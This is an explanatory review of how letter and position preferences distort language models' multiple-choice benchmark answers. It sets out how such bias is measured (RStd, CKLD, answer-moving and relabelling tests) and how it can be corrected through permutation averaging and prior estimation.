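# How letter and position bias distort language models' multiple-choice answers, and whether correcting it recovers what the model represents

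## How a language model turns a question into an answer letter

Multiple-choice questions are a standard test for language models, which are neural networks that continue a text by predicting its next token (a word or part of one). The examiner gives the model a question and a short list of lettered options, then grades the letter it returns. The format is popular largely because grading is so easy. MMLU, a benchmark with questions from 57 subjects, uses this format, and developers treat a model's MMLU score as a signal of its quality.

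In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that models choose some letters more often than others regardless of the options' content, a tendency they called selection bias. It can come from letter bias, a preference for a letter as a token, or from position bias, a preference for a place in the list. A wrong answer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the knowledge. One explanation is that the network has already represented the correct option internally, but a letter preference that enters late in the computation overrides it. Testing this explanation requires knowing how the model produces the letter.

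### From prompt to letter

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) built a set of deliberately easy questions for *Answer, Assemble, Ace*. One prompt reads "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", lists the options A. yellow, B. grey, C. blue and D. pink, and ends with "The correct answer is:".

The model splits this text into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step works on each token separately. Each step adds its result to the token's existing vector. This running sum is called the token's residual stream, and *Attention as Binding* (2025) describes it as accumulating information across layers.

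Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The vector at "yellow" therefore cannot reflect grey, blue or pink, which come later, and the model can compare all four options only once it has read the last one. It must give its answer at the final token, the colon. *InnerThoughts* (Chételat, Cotnareanu et al., 2025) describes the last steps. The model takes the residual stream at the last token after the last layer, normalises it, and multiplies it by a matrix that has one row for every entry in the vocabulary. This produces one score, or logit, for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. To affect the answer, whatever the network has worked out about corn must by then be in this one vector, along the directions that raise or lower the logits for A, B, C and D.

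The usual scoring rule takes the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer and ignores every other token. This matters little when the prompt makes clear that a letter should follow. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, found only 0.56 percent of the probability outside the option letters across 189 models. The rule also ignores the margin, so an answer that wins by 26 percent to 25 counts the same as one that wins by 99 to 1.

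### Judging, binding and outputting

To answer the question about corn with the letter A, the model must perform three operations. It must evaluate the options and select yellow, find the letter next to yellow (called letter binding), and output that letter by giving it the highest of the four logits.

A model can choose the wrong answer but still match it to the right letter and output that letter. For example, it might wrongly settle on grey, link grey to B and output B. Most readers assume that a wrong answer reflects this kind of error.

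Binding can fail even when the other steps succeed, and the corn question tests for this by giving the answer in the prompt. Every model that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested produced the right colour word when asked for the word, but some did poorly when asked for the letter. Olmo 7B, a model with published snapshots from its training, acquired the skill abruptly. Its accuracy on the colour questions rose from near chance to near 100 percent between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, while some of these snapshots still did poorly on harder benchmarks.

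The last stage that can fail is output, where the model has judged and bound correctly but something else pushes another letter's logit higher. Late letter bias would be one such failure, and even a small bias could change the answer in a model with narrow margins. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the earlier competent snapshots of Olmo ranked the letters correctly on the colour task with only small gaps between the letters' logits, and that these gaps widened with further training.

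A wrong letter could come from any of these failures or from a mixture of them. For now, the division describes what the task requires, and experiments are needed to show whether real networks keep the operations separate. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, give evidence from two small models that the winning option is determined before its letter, but they did not test how the known biases fit into that sequence.

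### A content score plus an offset

The simplest model of the distortion comes from Zheng and colleagues. They assume that the probability of a letter is proportional to a product: the model's prior for that letter, before the content of the options comes into account, times its belief in the option under the letter. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log probability of a letter = content score of the option under it + offset of that letter and place − log Z

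Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. It is the same for every letter, so it drops out when we compare them. In an ordinary prompt, A always comes first and D last, so a single offset here covers both letter and position. Separating their effects requires unusual prompts.

In an example with two options, the offset favours A over B by 1.0. If their content scores were equal, this offset alone would give A a probability of 73 percent and B 27 percent. The table shows the probability of the correct option for three content leads, where a lead is the correct option's content score minus the wrong option's.

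| Content lead of the correct option | No offset | Correct option under A | Correct option under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3.0 | 95% | 98% | 88% |
| +0.5 | 62% | 82% | 38% |
| −0.5 | 38% | 62% | 18% |

When the correct option leads by 3.0, the offset lowers the model's confidence but doesn't change its answer. When the lead is 0.5, the same offset reverses the answer if the correct option moves to B. In the bottom row, the content score favours the wrong option, but the offset makes the model answer correctly when the correct option is under A. An answer therefore depends on the order of the options exactly when the offset difference exceeds the gap in content scores.

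The offset model predicts that answers that change with option order should mostly be close calls, and they are. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) rotated the options of each question through every position for 41 model versions on 12 benchmarks. The gap between the two leading options in the original order predicted whether the answer would change, with a median AUC of 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the earlier study by Zheng and colleagues, dividing out the prior mostly changed answers in which the model had low confidence. These results support the offset model only weakly, because almost any disturbance, including one that varied at random from order to order, would change close calls first.

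This model assumes that reordering the options changes neither the content scores nor the offsets, and either assumption could well be false. Zheng and colleagues also average the offset over a sample of questions, which treats it as constant across the benchmark. Fei and colleagues found some reason to doubt that it is constant. They fitted a richer formula to 31,554 questions, in which a language model's score for an option is a content term plus an offset for its position, multiplied by a factor for how sharply that language model favors some options over others. As questions get harder relative to the language model's ability, a separate set of position preferences gradually replaces this score. If that is right, an offset measured on easy questions will be wrong for the hard questions, where it matters.

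It is less clear how much these terms contribute. The full formula correctly predicted a model's choice for 70.7 percent of unseen pairs of model and question. The figure was 70.6 percent without the position offset and 70.5 percent without the fallback. The differences may be small partly because each term can compensate when the other is removed. Another reason is that the formula gives every option of every question its own free parameters, which would largely absorb a lean towards A shared by all 189 models.

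The formula also does not show where in the network a preference enters. A preference added in the last layer can produce the same offset at the output as one added in the fifth layer that persists to the end. Ok and colleagues state that their results concern the observable effects of option order and leave the internal mechanism open.

### Probes, the logit lens and activation patching

Three instruments let researchers look at the stages before the output.

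A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies a hidden state by learned weights to predict a label. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) train two probes on the same hidden states. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model goes on to output. If a probe succeeds on new questions, a linear readout can recover the information from the hidden state. The model may still not use that information, because, as Wong and colleagues caution, the probe may be relying on a correlate or a by-product.

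The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the state at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. It needs no training and shows which letter would score highest if the computation stopped there. It detects only what the network has already turned into scores on vocabulary tokens, so the state may contain the correct option even when the lens does not show it.

In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on two prompts, for instance the corn question with yellow under A and then with yellow under B, copies one internal state from the second run into the first, and checks whether the answer changes. A change shows that the state has a causal effect on the output. But a full state contains everything the network holds at that point, so the swap alone does not show which part of the state changed the answer. The result also depends on the pair of prompts.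 Wiegreffe and colleagues patched only between prompts that the model answered correctly, so their results describe how right answers form, and applying them to biased wrong answers requires an extra assumption.

Probing and patching can give different results for the same internal state, because information can be readable well before it affects the answer. Wong and colleagues could read the winning option with a probe just after the end of the option list, but patching the directions the probe used there had a negligible effect on the answer letter. The same operation at the last token before the answer had a large effect.

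### The hypothesis

The explanation under test is that the network represents the correct answer, that a preference for certain letters enters after that representation has formed, and that removing the preference restores the answer.

The claim about representation concerns the questions that the model gets wrong, and a probe could score well overall because of questions the model already answers correctly. Park and colleagues report that knowledge probes beat the model's own answers by a wide margin on some benchmarks and barely beat them on others. They call the difference between probe and model performance the knowledge-prediction gap, and they suggest two explanations other than letter bias. Models may rush to a definite answer when the right choice is "undetermined", or models trained to write out intermediate steps may make poor use of their hidden states when they must answer at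 once. The rush to a definite answer is a preference about content. The model would avoid "undetermined" whichever letter labeled it, so no offset on letters could produce this preference.

Saying that the preference acts late means that the model judges the options first and the preference then overrides its verdict. This would be false if the preference already affected the judging, because there would be no unbiased verdict to override. It would also be false if binding failed, so that the model chose the right option but attached the wrong letter to it. Correcting the output can't show when the preference acts, because subtracting an offset from the final logits works equally well wherever the offset arose, as long as it reached the output as a simple addition.

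If removing the preference restores the answer the model represents, the corrected answer to each question should match the option the knowledge probe decoded from that question's hidden states. Higher accuracy alone does not show this, because the correction might fix one set of questions while the probe succeeds on another. Both results would then be real, but restoration would not explain the higher accuracy.

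If all three claims hold, a model that scores 60 percent on a benchmark represents the answers to more than 60 percent of the questions, and a better way of asking could bring out more of them. If the model misjudged the options, rearranging the letters will not help. Bias can also inflate a score. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal benchmarks, points out that a model that favours one position scores above chance whenever the correct option is there, and that nobody can tell this from recognising the content if each question is asked with the options in only one order.

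The two-option example suggests how the gains and losses combine. Suppose a benchmark places its correct options evenly under A and B. The model then answers correctly half the time, whether the content lead is +0.5 or −0.5. The offset lowers accuracy on close questions where the content score favors the correct option and raises it on close questions where the content score favors the wrong one, so its effect on the total depends on which kind is more common. Even when the total looks reasonable, comparisons between models can be unreliable. Ok and colleagues found that, before any correction, the order of the options changed which model scored higher in about 15 percent of model pairs on the same benchmark.

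## Measuring the preference and separating letter from position

The most direct way to find a letter preference is to count how often a model chooses each letter. If a test has equally many correct options under A, B, C and D, a model without a preference should choose each letter about a quarter of the time. Zheng and colleagues tested two models on 1,000 MMLU questions, with 250 correct options under each letter, and averaged the results over ten runs. Meta's llama-30B chose A most often, for 34.6 percent of the questions, and D least often, for 15.8 percent. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo chose C most often, for 32.3 percent, and D least often, for 19.6 percent.

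Counting how often a model chooses each letter can mislead when the answer key is uneven. Suppose a test of 400 questions has 160 correct options under A and 80 under each of B, C and D. A model with no letter preference gets three quarters of the questions right under every letter and spreads its errors evenly. It would choose A 140 times, or 35 percent of the time, and each other letter about 87 times, or 22 percent, so it would wrongly appear to prefer A. On the same test, a model with a bias against A could choose all four letters equally often. Real keys can be uneven too. In the Ukrainian exam for judges used in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, 28.9 percent of the correct options are under A and 21.5 percent are under D.

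### Moving the correct answer

The answer-moving test avoids this problem. The examiner rearranges every question so that the correct option comes first, runs the whole benchmark, and then does the same for each of the other places. A model that judged only the content would get the same score every time. Zheng and colleagues ran the test on MMLU in 2023, with no worked examples in the prompt. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

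| Model | Original order | All correct at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

When every correct answer is placed at A, llama-30B scores higher than gpt-3.5-turbo, although it scores 14 points lower in the original order. Llama-30B's scores for the four answer positions average 53.4, almost the same as its score in the original order. The original correct answers are spread evenly enough across the letters that gains at the favoured position offset losses at the others, so a large preference can leave the overall score nearly unchanged.

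Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, repeated the test on 11 open models. Llama2-7b scored 66.4 percent when the correct answers were all at A and 23.4 percent when they were all at D, worse than guessing. Its chat version, the same network after further training, did best at B (69.4 percent) and scored only 30.8 percent at A. This training changed which letter the model favoured but did not make it neutral. Yi-6b, a model of similar size from another developer, scored between 58.6 and 64.4 percent wherever the answer was.

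### Recall, RStd and CKLD

Answer-moving requires one run of the benchmark for each place. A cheaper measure needs only one run in total. The recall for a letter is the share of questions with the correct option under that letter that the model answers correctly. Zheng and colleagues summarise the recalls by their standard deviation, which they call RStd:

RStd = √[ (1/k) × Σ (recall of letter i − mean recall)² ], where k is the number of letters.

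Suppose a model's recalls are 80 percent for A, 70 for B, 60 for C and 50 for D. The mean is 65, so the deviations are 15, 5, −5 and −15. Their squares average 125, and the square root of that gives an RStd of 11.2 points. In the unevenly keyed test above, the model without a preference has a recall of 75 percent for every letter, so its RStd is zero.

RStd assumes that the questions keyed to A are about as hard as those keyed to D. Zheng and colleagues checked this by shuffling the options at random, and the measured bias hardly changed. RStd also depends on the size of the test, because even an unbiased model's recalls differ a little by chance in a finite sample. Chance alone would produce an RStd of about 0.7 on MMLU's 14,042 questions at 67 percent accuracy, and between 4 and 5 on 300 questions at 35 percent accuracy.

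Equal recalls can still hide a lopsided pattern of errors. Imagine a balanced test on which a model gets 60 percent right under every letter but picks D whenever it errs, or A if D was the correct answer. Its RStd is zero, yet it chooses D 45 percent of the time. Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, make the general point that recall-based measures miss whether the model chooses each letter at the right rate. They propose the Choice Kullback-Leibler Divergence, or CKLD:

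CKLD = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of correct options under letter i, and qᵢ is the share of the model's answers that are letter i. The sum is zero when the two sets of shares agree and grows as they diverge. For the 1,000 balanced questions, the shares that Zheng and colleagues report give a CKLD of 0.040 for llama-30B and 0.017 for gpt-3.5-turbo, using natural logarithms. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Choi and colleagues measured 0.494 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a later Meta model whose answers were very heavily skewed, mostly towards D.

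CKLD adjusts for the answer key but does not fully remove its influence. In the 400-question example, the model without a preference has a CKLD of about 0.005 because its errors make its choices more even than the key. Choi and colleagues also found that the favoured letters stand out more among a model's wrong answers. This fits the idea that the preference determines the model's choice when the content of the question doesn't settle it. Some of the effect is arithmetic, though, because most of the extra choices of a favoured letter are bound to be wrong.

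### Is it the letter or the place?

In an ordinary prompt, each letter always appears in the same position, so none of these measures can separate letter bias from position bias. Zheng and colleagues tried to separate them after testing 20 models on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions with five options. Four llama models of different sizes showed no common pattern of preference, even though Meta had trained them on the same data. Adding worked examples to the prompt could also change a model's preference. With no examples, llama-30B avoided C, but with five it favoured C.

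The shuffling ablation keeps the options in order but shuffles their letters. The corn question from the previous section might read B. yellow, D. grey, A. blue, C. pink. Over many questions, every letter appears in every position. If the model favoured a position, that advantage would be spread across the letters, so their recalls would even out and RStd would fall. If it favoured a letter, RStd would stay high.

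The removal ablation deletes the letters and asks the model to answer with the text of an option. A letter bias then has nothing to act on, and any bias that remains should come from position. The results for gpt-3.5-turbo, along with those for two other sets of labels, were as follows:

| Labels | RStd, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU | RStd, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
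| A, B, C, D in order | 5.5 | 67.2 | 3.3 | 84.3 |
| A, B, C, D shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9 | 3.7 | 80.3 |
| No labels | 1.0 | 66.7 | 0.6 | 84.9 |
| a, b, c, d in order | 6.8 | 67.0 | 2.1 | 83.1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 in order | 3.8 | 65.8 | 2.1 | 82.3 |

On MMLU, shuffling the letters barely changed RStd, while removing them lowered it to 1.0, close to what chance alone would produce. Zheng and colleagues concluded that letter bias, which they call token bias, was a main cause and that position mattered less.

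The two ablations agree well for gpt-3.5-turbo, but the results for some other models are less clear. Removing the letters reduced the bias of llama-30B and falcon-40B but left it pronounced. In llama-2-13B and llama-2-70B, removing the letters slightly raised RStd on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Zheng and colleagues suggest that letter bias and position bias had partly cancelled each other in these models. Their correction method, PriDe, removes both biases together, so it does not depend on how much each contributes.

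Alzahrani and colleagues repeated the shuffling test but moved each option together with its letter, so the corn list might read C. blue, A. yellow, D. pink, B. grey. This also breaks the link between letter and position. The change in RStd varied so widely across their 11 models that they didn't think the test could rule out position bias.

Alzahrani and colleagues then replaced A, B, C and D with rare characters, such as a section sign and a Cyrillic letter. These have no familiar order, whereas an A may suggest "first" even when it is shuffled. On MMLU as a whole, every model became less accurate with the new symbols and most became more biased. In a further experiment, they shuffled only the rare symbols or only the option texts. The models still favoured some symbols over others, but the amount of bias changed unpredictably from model to model.

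The further experiment is weak evidence for either side. It used about 300 questions from three MMLU subjects, and the models got 24 to 45 percent of them right when Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled the options with ordinary letters. With so few questions, chance could change RStd by several points, so some of the unpredictability may be noise. The result on all of MMLU is firmer, and it counts against the idea that models prefer A simply because it is a common token. A model could also have preferences among rare tokens. It might link an unfamiliar symbol to an option less reliably, which would weaken the content signal and let a small preference decide more answers. Alzahrani and colleagues say they could not quantify the two effects separately. In *Unveiling Selection Biases*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) also treat sensitivity to order and to tokens as two things to measure, and report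 that both significantly affect models' choices.

### Why removing the letters changes the task

The removal ablation eliminates the need for letter binding as well as the letter preference, because the model answers with the text of an option. The large drop in RStd is therefore not decisive evidence that the preference is the underlying cause of the bias. If a model binds poorly and falls back on a favourite letter whenever binding fails, removing the letters will eliminate the bias even though poor binding caused the preference.

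Removing the letters also changes how answers are scored. For open models, Zheng and colleagues calculated the probability of each option's text, adjusted for length, and took the highest-scoring option as the answer. Unlike the probability of a letter, this score depends directly on the option's wording, so a common phrase can beat a rare one for reasons unrelated to the question. Accuracy usually fell under this method, so they advise against removing letters as a practical remedy.

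Alzahrani and colleagues tested hybrid scoring, which uses the ordinary prompt, letters included, but scores the text of each option instead of its letter. It produced less bias than letter scoring on both MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Because both methods use the same prompt, the extra bias comes from requiring the model to answer with a letter, not from the letters in the list. This supports Zheng and colleagues' view that letters matter, but it leaves open whether the model prefers certain letters or fails to bind letters to their options.

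How an experimenter reads the answer can change the result a great deal, even when the answer is a letter. Choi and colleagues scored Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ARC-Challenge from the logits of the letters and found an accuracy of 52.3 percent and a CKLD of 0.494. When they treated it as a closed model, with no access to its probabilities, accuracy was 65.7 percent and CKLD was 0.007. The same change barely affected Mistral-7B's CKLD, which went from 0.040 to 0.036.

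Their scoring may have contributed, since it adds the logit of "A" to the logit of "A" with a space in front. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so a form the model would almost never write counts as much as the form it would write. Whatever the reason, most of the skew in Llama-3's letter scores was missing from the answers it gave as text. Researchers who study hidden states usually take the letter scores as the model's answer, so with a model like this one they could be explaining a bias that users would hardly see.

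A low bias score can also be meaningless, because random answers spread evenly over the positions. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, tested Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, on MMLU with labels removed, with the order shuffled, and with both changes at once. With both changes, the divergence of its choices from an even spread fell from 0.0191 to 0.0018, but its accuracy fell from 67.6 percent to 23.8, about what guessing would give. A fault in matching the unlabelled answers to the shuffled options seems a more likely cause than the reliance on shortcuts that Jeong and colleagues infer, because accuracy was still 67.1 percent with only the labels removed and 64.6 percent with only the order shuffled. With accuracy near chance, the low divergence is not evidence of how strongly the model prefers any letter or position.

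### Recent models with the question hidden

Another way to reveal a preference is to remove the content that competes with it. Jeong and colleagues use null prompts, which ask the model to pick one of several random strings of letters. Over thousands of such prompts, the share of choices in each position estimates the model's preference. Position preference also affected Claude 3 Haiku's answers to real questions. When the researchers put the correct MMLU answers only in positions the model seldom chose, its accuracy fell from 67.0 to 53.3 percent.

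*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) applies a similar idea to much newer models. The model sees only the four options of a legal question and has to guess which is correct. Because the options are real legal statements, a model with legal knowledge may recognise the right one. To separate this recognition from a preference for a letter or position, the study ran the answer-moving test on 400 questions with three models.

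Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the last option 45.0 percent of the time and the first option 7.7 percent. Its accuracy ranged from 12.2 percent when the correct option came first to 65.0 percent when it came last. If Sonnet had ignored the options' content, its accuracy at each position would have equalled how often it chose that position, and the four accuracies would have added up to 100 percent. They added up to 143 percent, so Sonnet was also recognising some of the correct options. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored about 50 percent wherever the correct option was.

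The study also gave 8,128 questions, in their published order, to 19 models. The table shows where some of the models placed their answers. The last column gives each model's accuracy above what its habit alone would have produced, in percentage points.

| Model, question hidden | A | B | C | D | Accuracy beyond habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 24% | 27% | 27% | 22% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28% | 26% | 26% | 20% | +24.0 |
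| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 24% | 26% | 24% | +1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 20% | 30% | 42% | +8.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5% | 21% | 31% | 43% | +1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2% | 59% | 29% | 10% | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 0% | 7% | 1% | +0.5 |

Twelve of the 19 models chose A less than 15 percent of the time, although A was correct for 29 percent of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B chose A nearly every time. It scored 29.2 percent, better than guessing, almost entirely because A is overrepresented in the answer key.

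GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may spread their answers evenly partly because they recognise the correct options and so follow the answer key. But gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, recognised almost no correct options and still spread its answers evenly. Evidently, a model can lack a strong preference even when it has no content to guide it.

The study then changed the labels. Sonnet chose the first option 9.2 percent of the time with Latin letters, 9.8 percent with Cyrillic letters and 9.0 percent with digits. Its preference for the last option varied more, at 41.5 percent with Latin letters, 47.7 percent with Cyrillic letters and 31.0 percent with digits. *Gated Against One Model* concludes that the bias on these questions depends mainly on position and less on the label.

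Zheng and colleagues had seen a similar result with gpt-3.5-turbo and drawn the opposite conclusion. Switching to lower-case letters or digits didn't remove the bias, which they counted as support for letter bias. The result doesn't really favour their view. A preference for the token A should disappear or move when A is no longer in the prompt, whereas a preference for the first position should stay. RStd can't distinguish these outcomes because it measures how uneven the recalls are, not which label or position is favoured. The shares reported for Sonnet do distinguish them, and those for the first position support position bias.

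Relabelling in order still can't distinguish a model that avoids the first label from one that avoids the first position, because 1 comes first in its sequence just as A does in the alphabet. Shuffling the labels while hiding the question would separate these two explanations. The difference between Sonnet and gpt-3.5-turbo could also be real, since preferences vary so much even within a family of models.

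### Recent models with the question visible

Hiding the question shows that a preference exists, but exaggerates how often it decides an answer, because a complete question gives the model much more information to use.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on the entrance exam for American law schools. The larger of Ku's two question sets had 1,037 questions with five options each. The models answered these questions with the options in their original order and then with the options shuffled. No model's accuracy changed by as much as one percentage point. GPT-5 went from 98.8 to 98.7 percent and Claude Opus 4 from 97.9 to 98.0.

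Stable accuracy does not rule out position bias, because random shuffling moves about as many correct answers into a model's preferred position as out of it. Llama-30B's average over the four positions was also close to its ordinary score, even though its preference was strong enough to move that score by 27 points. For the same reason, the nearly equal gains and losses that Ku observed do not rule out position bias. Ku's stronger evidence is that none of the models' letter counts differed significantly from an even spread. With more than 1,000 questions, a preference as large as llama-30B's would have been obvious.

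Even DeepSeek's two small distilled models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed no letter preference. DeepSeek trained them to imitate the written reasoning of its larger R1. They got only 57 and 63 percent of the questions right, so near-perfect accuracy cannot explain their lack of a preference. Shuffling changed whether they were right on 25 to 30 percent of the questions, but their answers were unstable anyway. When Ku asked the same question five times, the 7-billion-parameter model gave the same answer every time on only 35 percent of questions, and the 8-billion-parameter model on 45 percent.

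Writing out the reasoning may therefore weaken a letter preference even in a model that reasons badly, though it isn't certain that the reasoning is responsible. When Zheng and colleagues asked gpt-3.5-turbo to think step by step, its RStd on MMLU fell only from 5.5 to 4.5. However, that model had not been trained as a reasoning model, and the two studies used different questions. Ku also turned off thinking in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, but compared only their accuracy, which stayed above 95 percent on the larger test. An answer-moving test with thinking on and off would show more directly whether reasoning weakens the preference.

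In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) used a setting closer to the usual benchmark. They gave each model 899 questions from Chilean teachers' exams, with three worked examples and an instruction to reply with only a letter. To move the correct option, they swapped it with the option in the target position. Some models did worse when the correct answer was at D. Because D was always both the fourth label and the fourth position, Lelièvre and colleagues note that they can't tell whether the models avoided the letter or the position. The average score across the four placements was very close to the ordinary score, as it had been for the 2023 models.

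Among recent models, the largest documented preferences appear when the prompt hides the question, though GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and gpt-oss-120b show little preference even then. Some models are still biased against D when they see the question but must answer immediately with a letter. Reasoning models show no significant letter preference on the LSAT. The strongest systems therefore provide few biased wrong answers to study. GPT-5 missed about 12 of the 1,037 LSAT questions, and shuffling the options changed whether it was right on five questions.

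## Correcting the output by reordering options or dividing out the prior

Two corrections need only the model's letter scores. Permutation averaging repeats the question with the options in several orders, so that every option appears under the favoured letter, and averages each option's scores. Prior estimation measures how much the model favours each letter and divides that preference out. Both assume the formula from the first section, in which a letter's log-probability is a content score plus an offset, and both can fail when it doesn't hold.

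### Full and cyclic orders

The corn question has four options, which can appear in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. A full permutation average runs the model on all of them. With n options, it takes n! runs, or 120 for five options and 3,628,800 for ten.

The cyclic version needs only n runs. The examiner moves the first option to the end of the list, runs the model again, and repeats until the list is back where it started:

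| Run | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yellow | grey | blue | pink |
| 2 | grey | blue | pink | yellow |
| 3 | blue | pink | yellow | grey |
| 4 | pink | yellow | grey | blue |

Each colour appears under each letter exactly once. To score yellow, the examiner takes the probability of A from run 1, D from run 2, C from run 3 and B from run 4, and combines the four numbers. Zheng and colleagues used the cyclic version as their standard of comparison. They also tried other sets of orders that put every option under every letter once and found no notable difference.

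### Votes, probabilities and log-probabilities

The runs can be combined in several ways, and the method can change the answer. For example, in a question with two options, X and Y, the content score might favour X by 0.5 while the offset favours the letter A by 1.5.

| Order | Log-odds of X over Y | Probability of X | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| X under A, Y under B | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 | 88% | A, meaning X |
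| Y under A, X under B | 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0 | 27% | A, meaning Y |

The model outputs A both times, so a vote ties at one each. Averaging the probabilities gives X 57.5 percent, which favors the right option but with too little confidence. Averaging the log-odds gives (2.0 − 1.0) / 2 = 0.5, which is exactly the content score, or a probability of 62 percent.

The result generalises to any number of options. *AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a system that uses a language model to make small decisions, such as which of 20 skills should handle a user's request. In each run, an option's log-probability is its content score plus the offset of its current place, minus log Z. Over a full cycle, each option occupies every place once, so the offsets add the same amount to every option's total. The log Z terms are also the same for every option, so the totals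 differ only because of the content scores.

Averaging probabilities has no such guarantee, and with three options it can pick the wrong winner. Let the content beliefs be 0.45 for X, 0.50 for Y and 0.05 for Z, and let the prior be 0.70 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.05 for C. The three cyclic runs give these probabilities:

| Order (A, B, C) | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
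| Y, Z, X | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Z, X, Y | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Average probability | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| From averaged log-probabilities | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

X wins the vote by two to one and has the highest average probability, although the content belief favours Y. In two of the three orders, X comes just before Y and so has the better letter. If the examiner averaged probabilities over all six orders, X and Y would have the better letter equally often, and Y would win.

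Averaging log-probabilities can let one extreme run outweigh the rest. An option with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.0001 has an average of 0.30, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives only 0.05, so it would lose to an option that scored 0.2 every time. If the low value comes from an offset, the other options get the same penalty when their turn comes, but if it comes from a quirk of one prompt, the log average gives that quirk too much weight.

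### What the rotations leave unchanged

Rotating a list changes every option's position but mostly keeps the same options next to each other. In the corn question, grey comes right after yellow in three of the four runs, and in the fourth yellow is last and grey is first. The 24 possible orders of four options fall into six such cycles, and a cyclic average uses only one of them. If the offset formula were exact, averaging over any of the six would give the same answer.

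Even after averaging over rotations of the option list, a model's answer often still depends on the order of the options. Zhang and colleagues tested 11 models on two tasks with 20 options each, one about the purpose of a bank customer's message and one about the topic of a newsgroup post. Reversing the list changed the raw answer on about 33 percent of items in both tasks. After averaging over all 20 rotations, reversing the list still changed 14 percent of answers on the banking task and 18 percent on the newsgroup task. An additive letter or position preference cannot cause these remaining changes, because averaging would have cancelled it.

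On a third task, with only two options, the averaging reduced the changes from 18 percent to zero. This result was guaranteed, because two options have only two orders, so both lists produce the same pair of prompts.

Zhang (2026), in *IJev*, tested the AnyJev correction on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, shuffling the options changed 48.6 percent of the raw answers and 23.9 percent of the corrected ones. The correction also raised accuracy from 40.9 to 46.4 percent.

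IJev first asks the model a separate yes-or-no question about each option and sorts the options by the result, so their order doesn't depend on how the user listed them. It then takes a cyclic average, sorts the options again by the new scores, and repeats this for up to 20 rounds. The final answer is the average over the rounds. Shuffling the user's list therefore never changes the answer.

A zero rate of this kind doesn't show that the bias is gone. Sorting the options alphabetically and asking once would also give a zero rate, but the model would then favour whichever option came first in the alphabet. On MMLU-Pro, 20 rounds gave Qwen3-4B an accuracy of 46.0 percent, no better than the single cyclic average. With 20 options, the 20 rounds take 400 runs, plus the yes-or-no questions.

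### Deriving the prior from reordered questions

The reordered runs also give the prior. In the two-option example, the log-odds of A over B were 2.0 in the first order and 1.0 in the second, and their average, 1.5, is the letter offset. Averaging the same two runs by option instead of by letter gives the content score.

PriDe, the method of Zheng and colleagues, uses this to avoid reordering every question. It starts from the factorisation

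P(letter i) = prior(i) × belief(option under letter i) / Z

and makes two independence assumptions. The belief in an option does not depend on the order of the options, and the prior for a letter does not depend on it either, though it may differ from question to question. Taking logarithms and averaging over the n cyclic orders gives

average log P(letter i) = log prior(i) + average log belief over all options − average log Z

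Every option appears once under letter i, so the second term is the same for every letter, as is the third. Applying the softmax function to the averages removes both terms and leaves the prior for that question. The calculation doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

The algorithm then has four steps:

1. Pick a small random sample of the test questions, for instance 5 percent.
2. Run each sampled question in all n cyclic orders. Answer it by averaging the probabilities of each option, and calculate its prior with the formula above.
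3. Average these priors to get one global prior.
4. Run every other question once, in its original order. Divide the probability of each letter by the global prior and choose the largest result.

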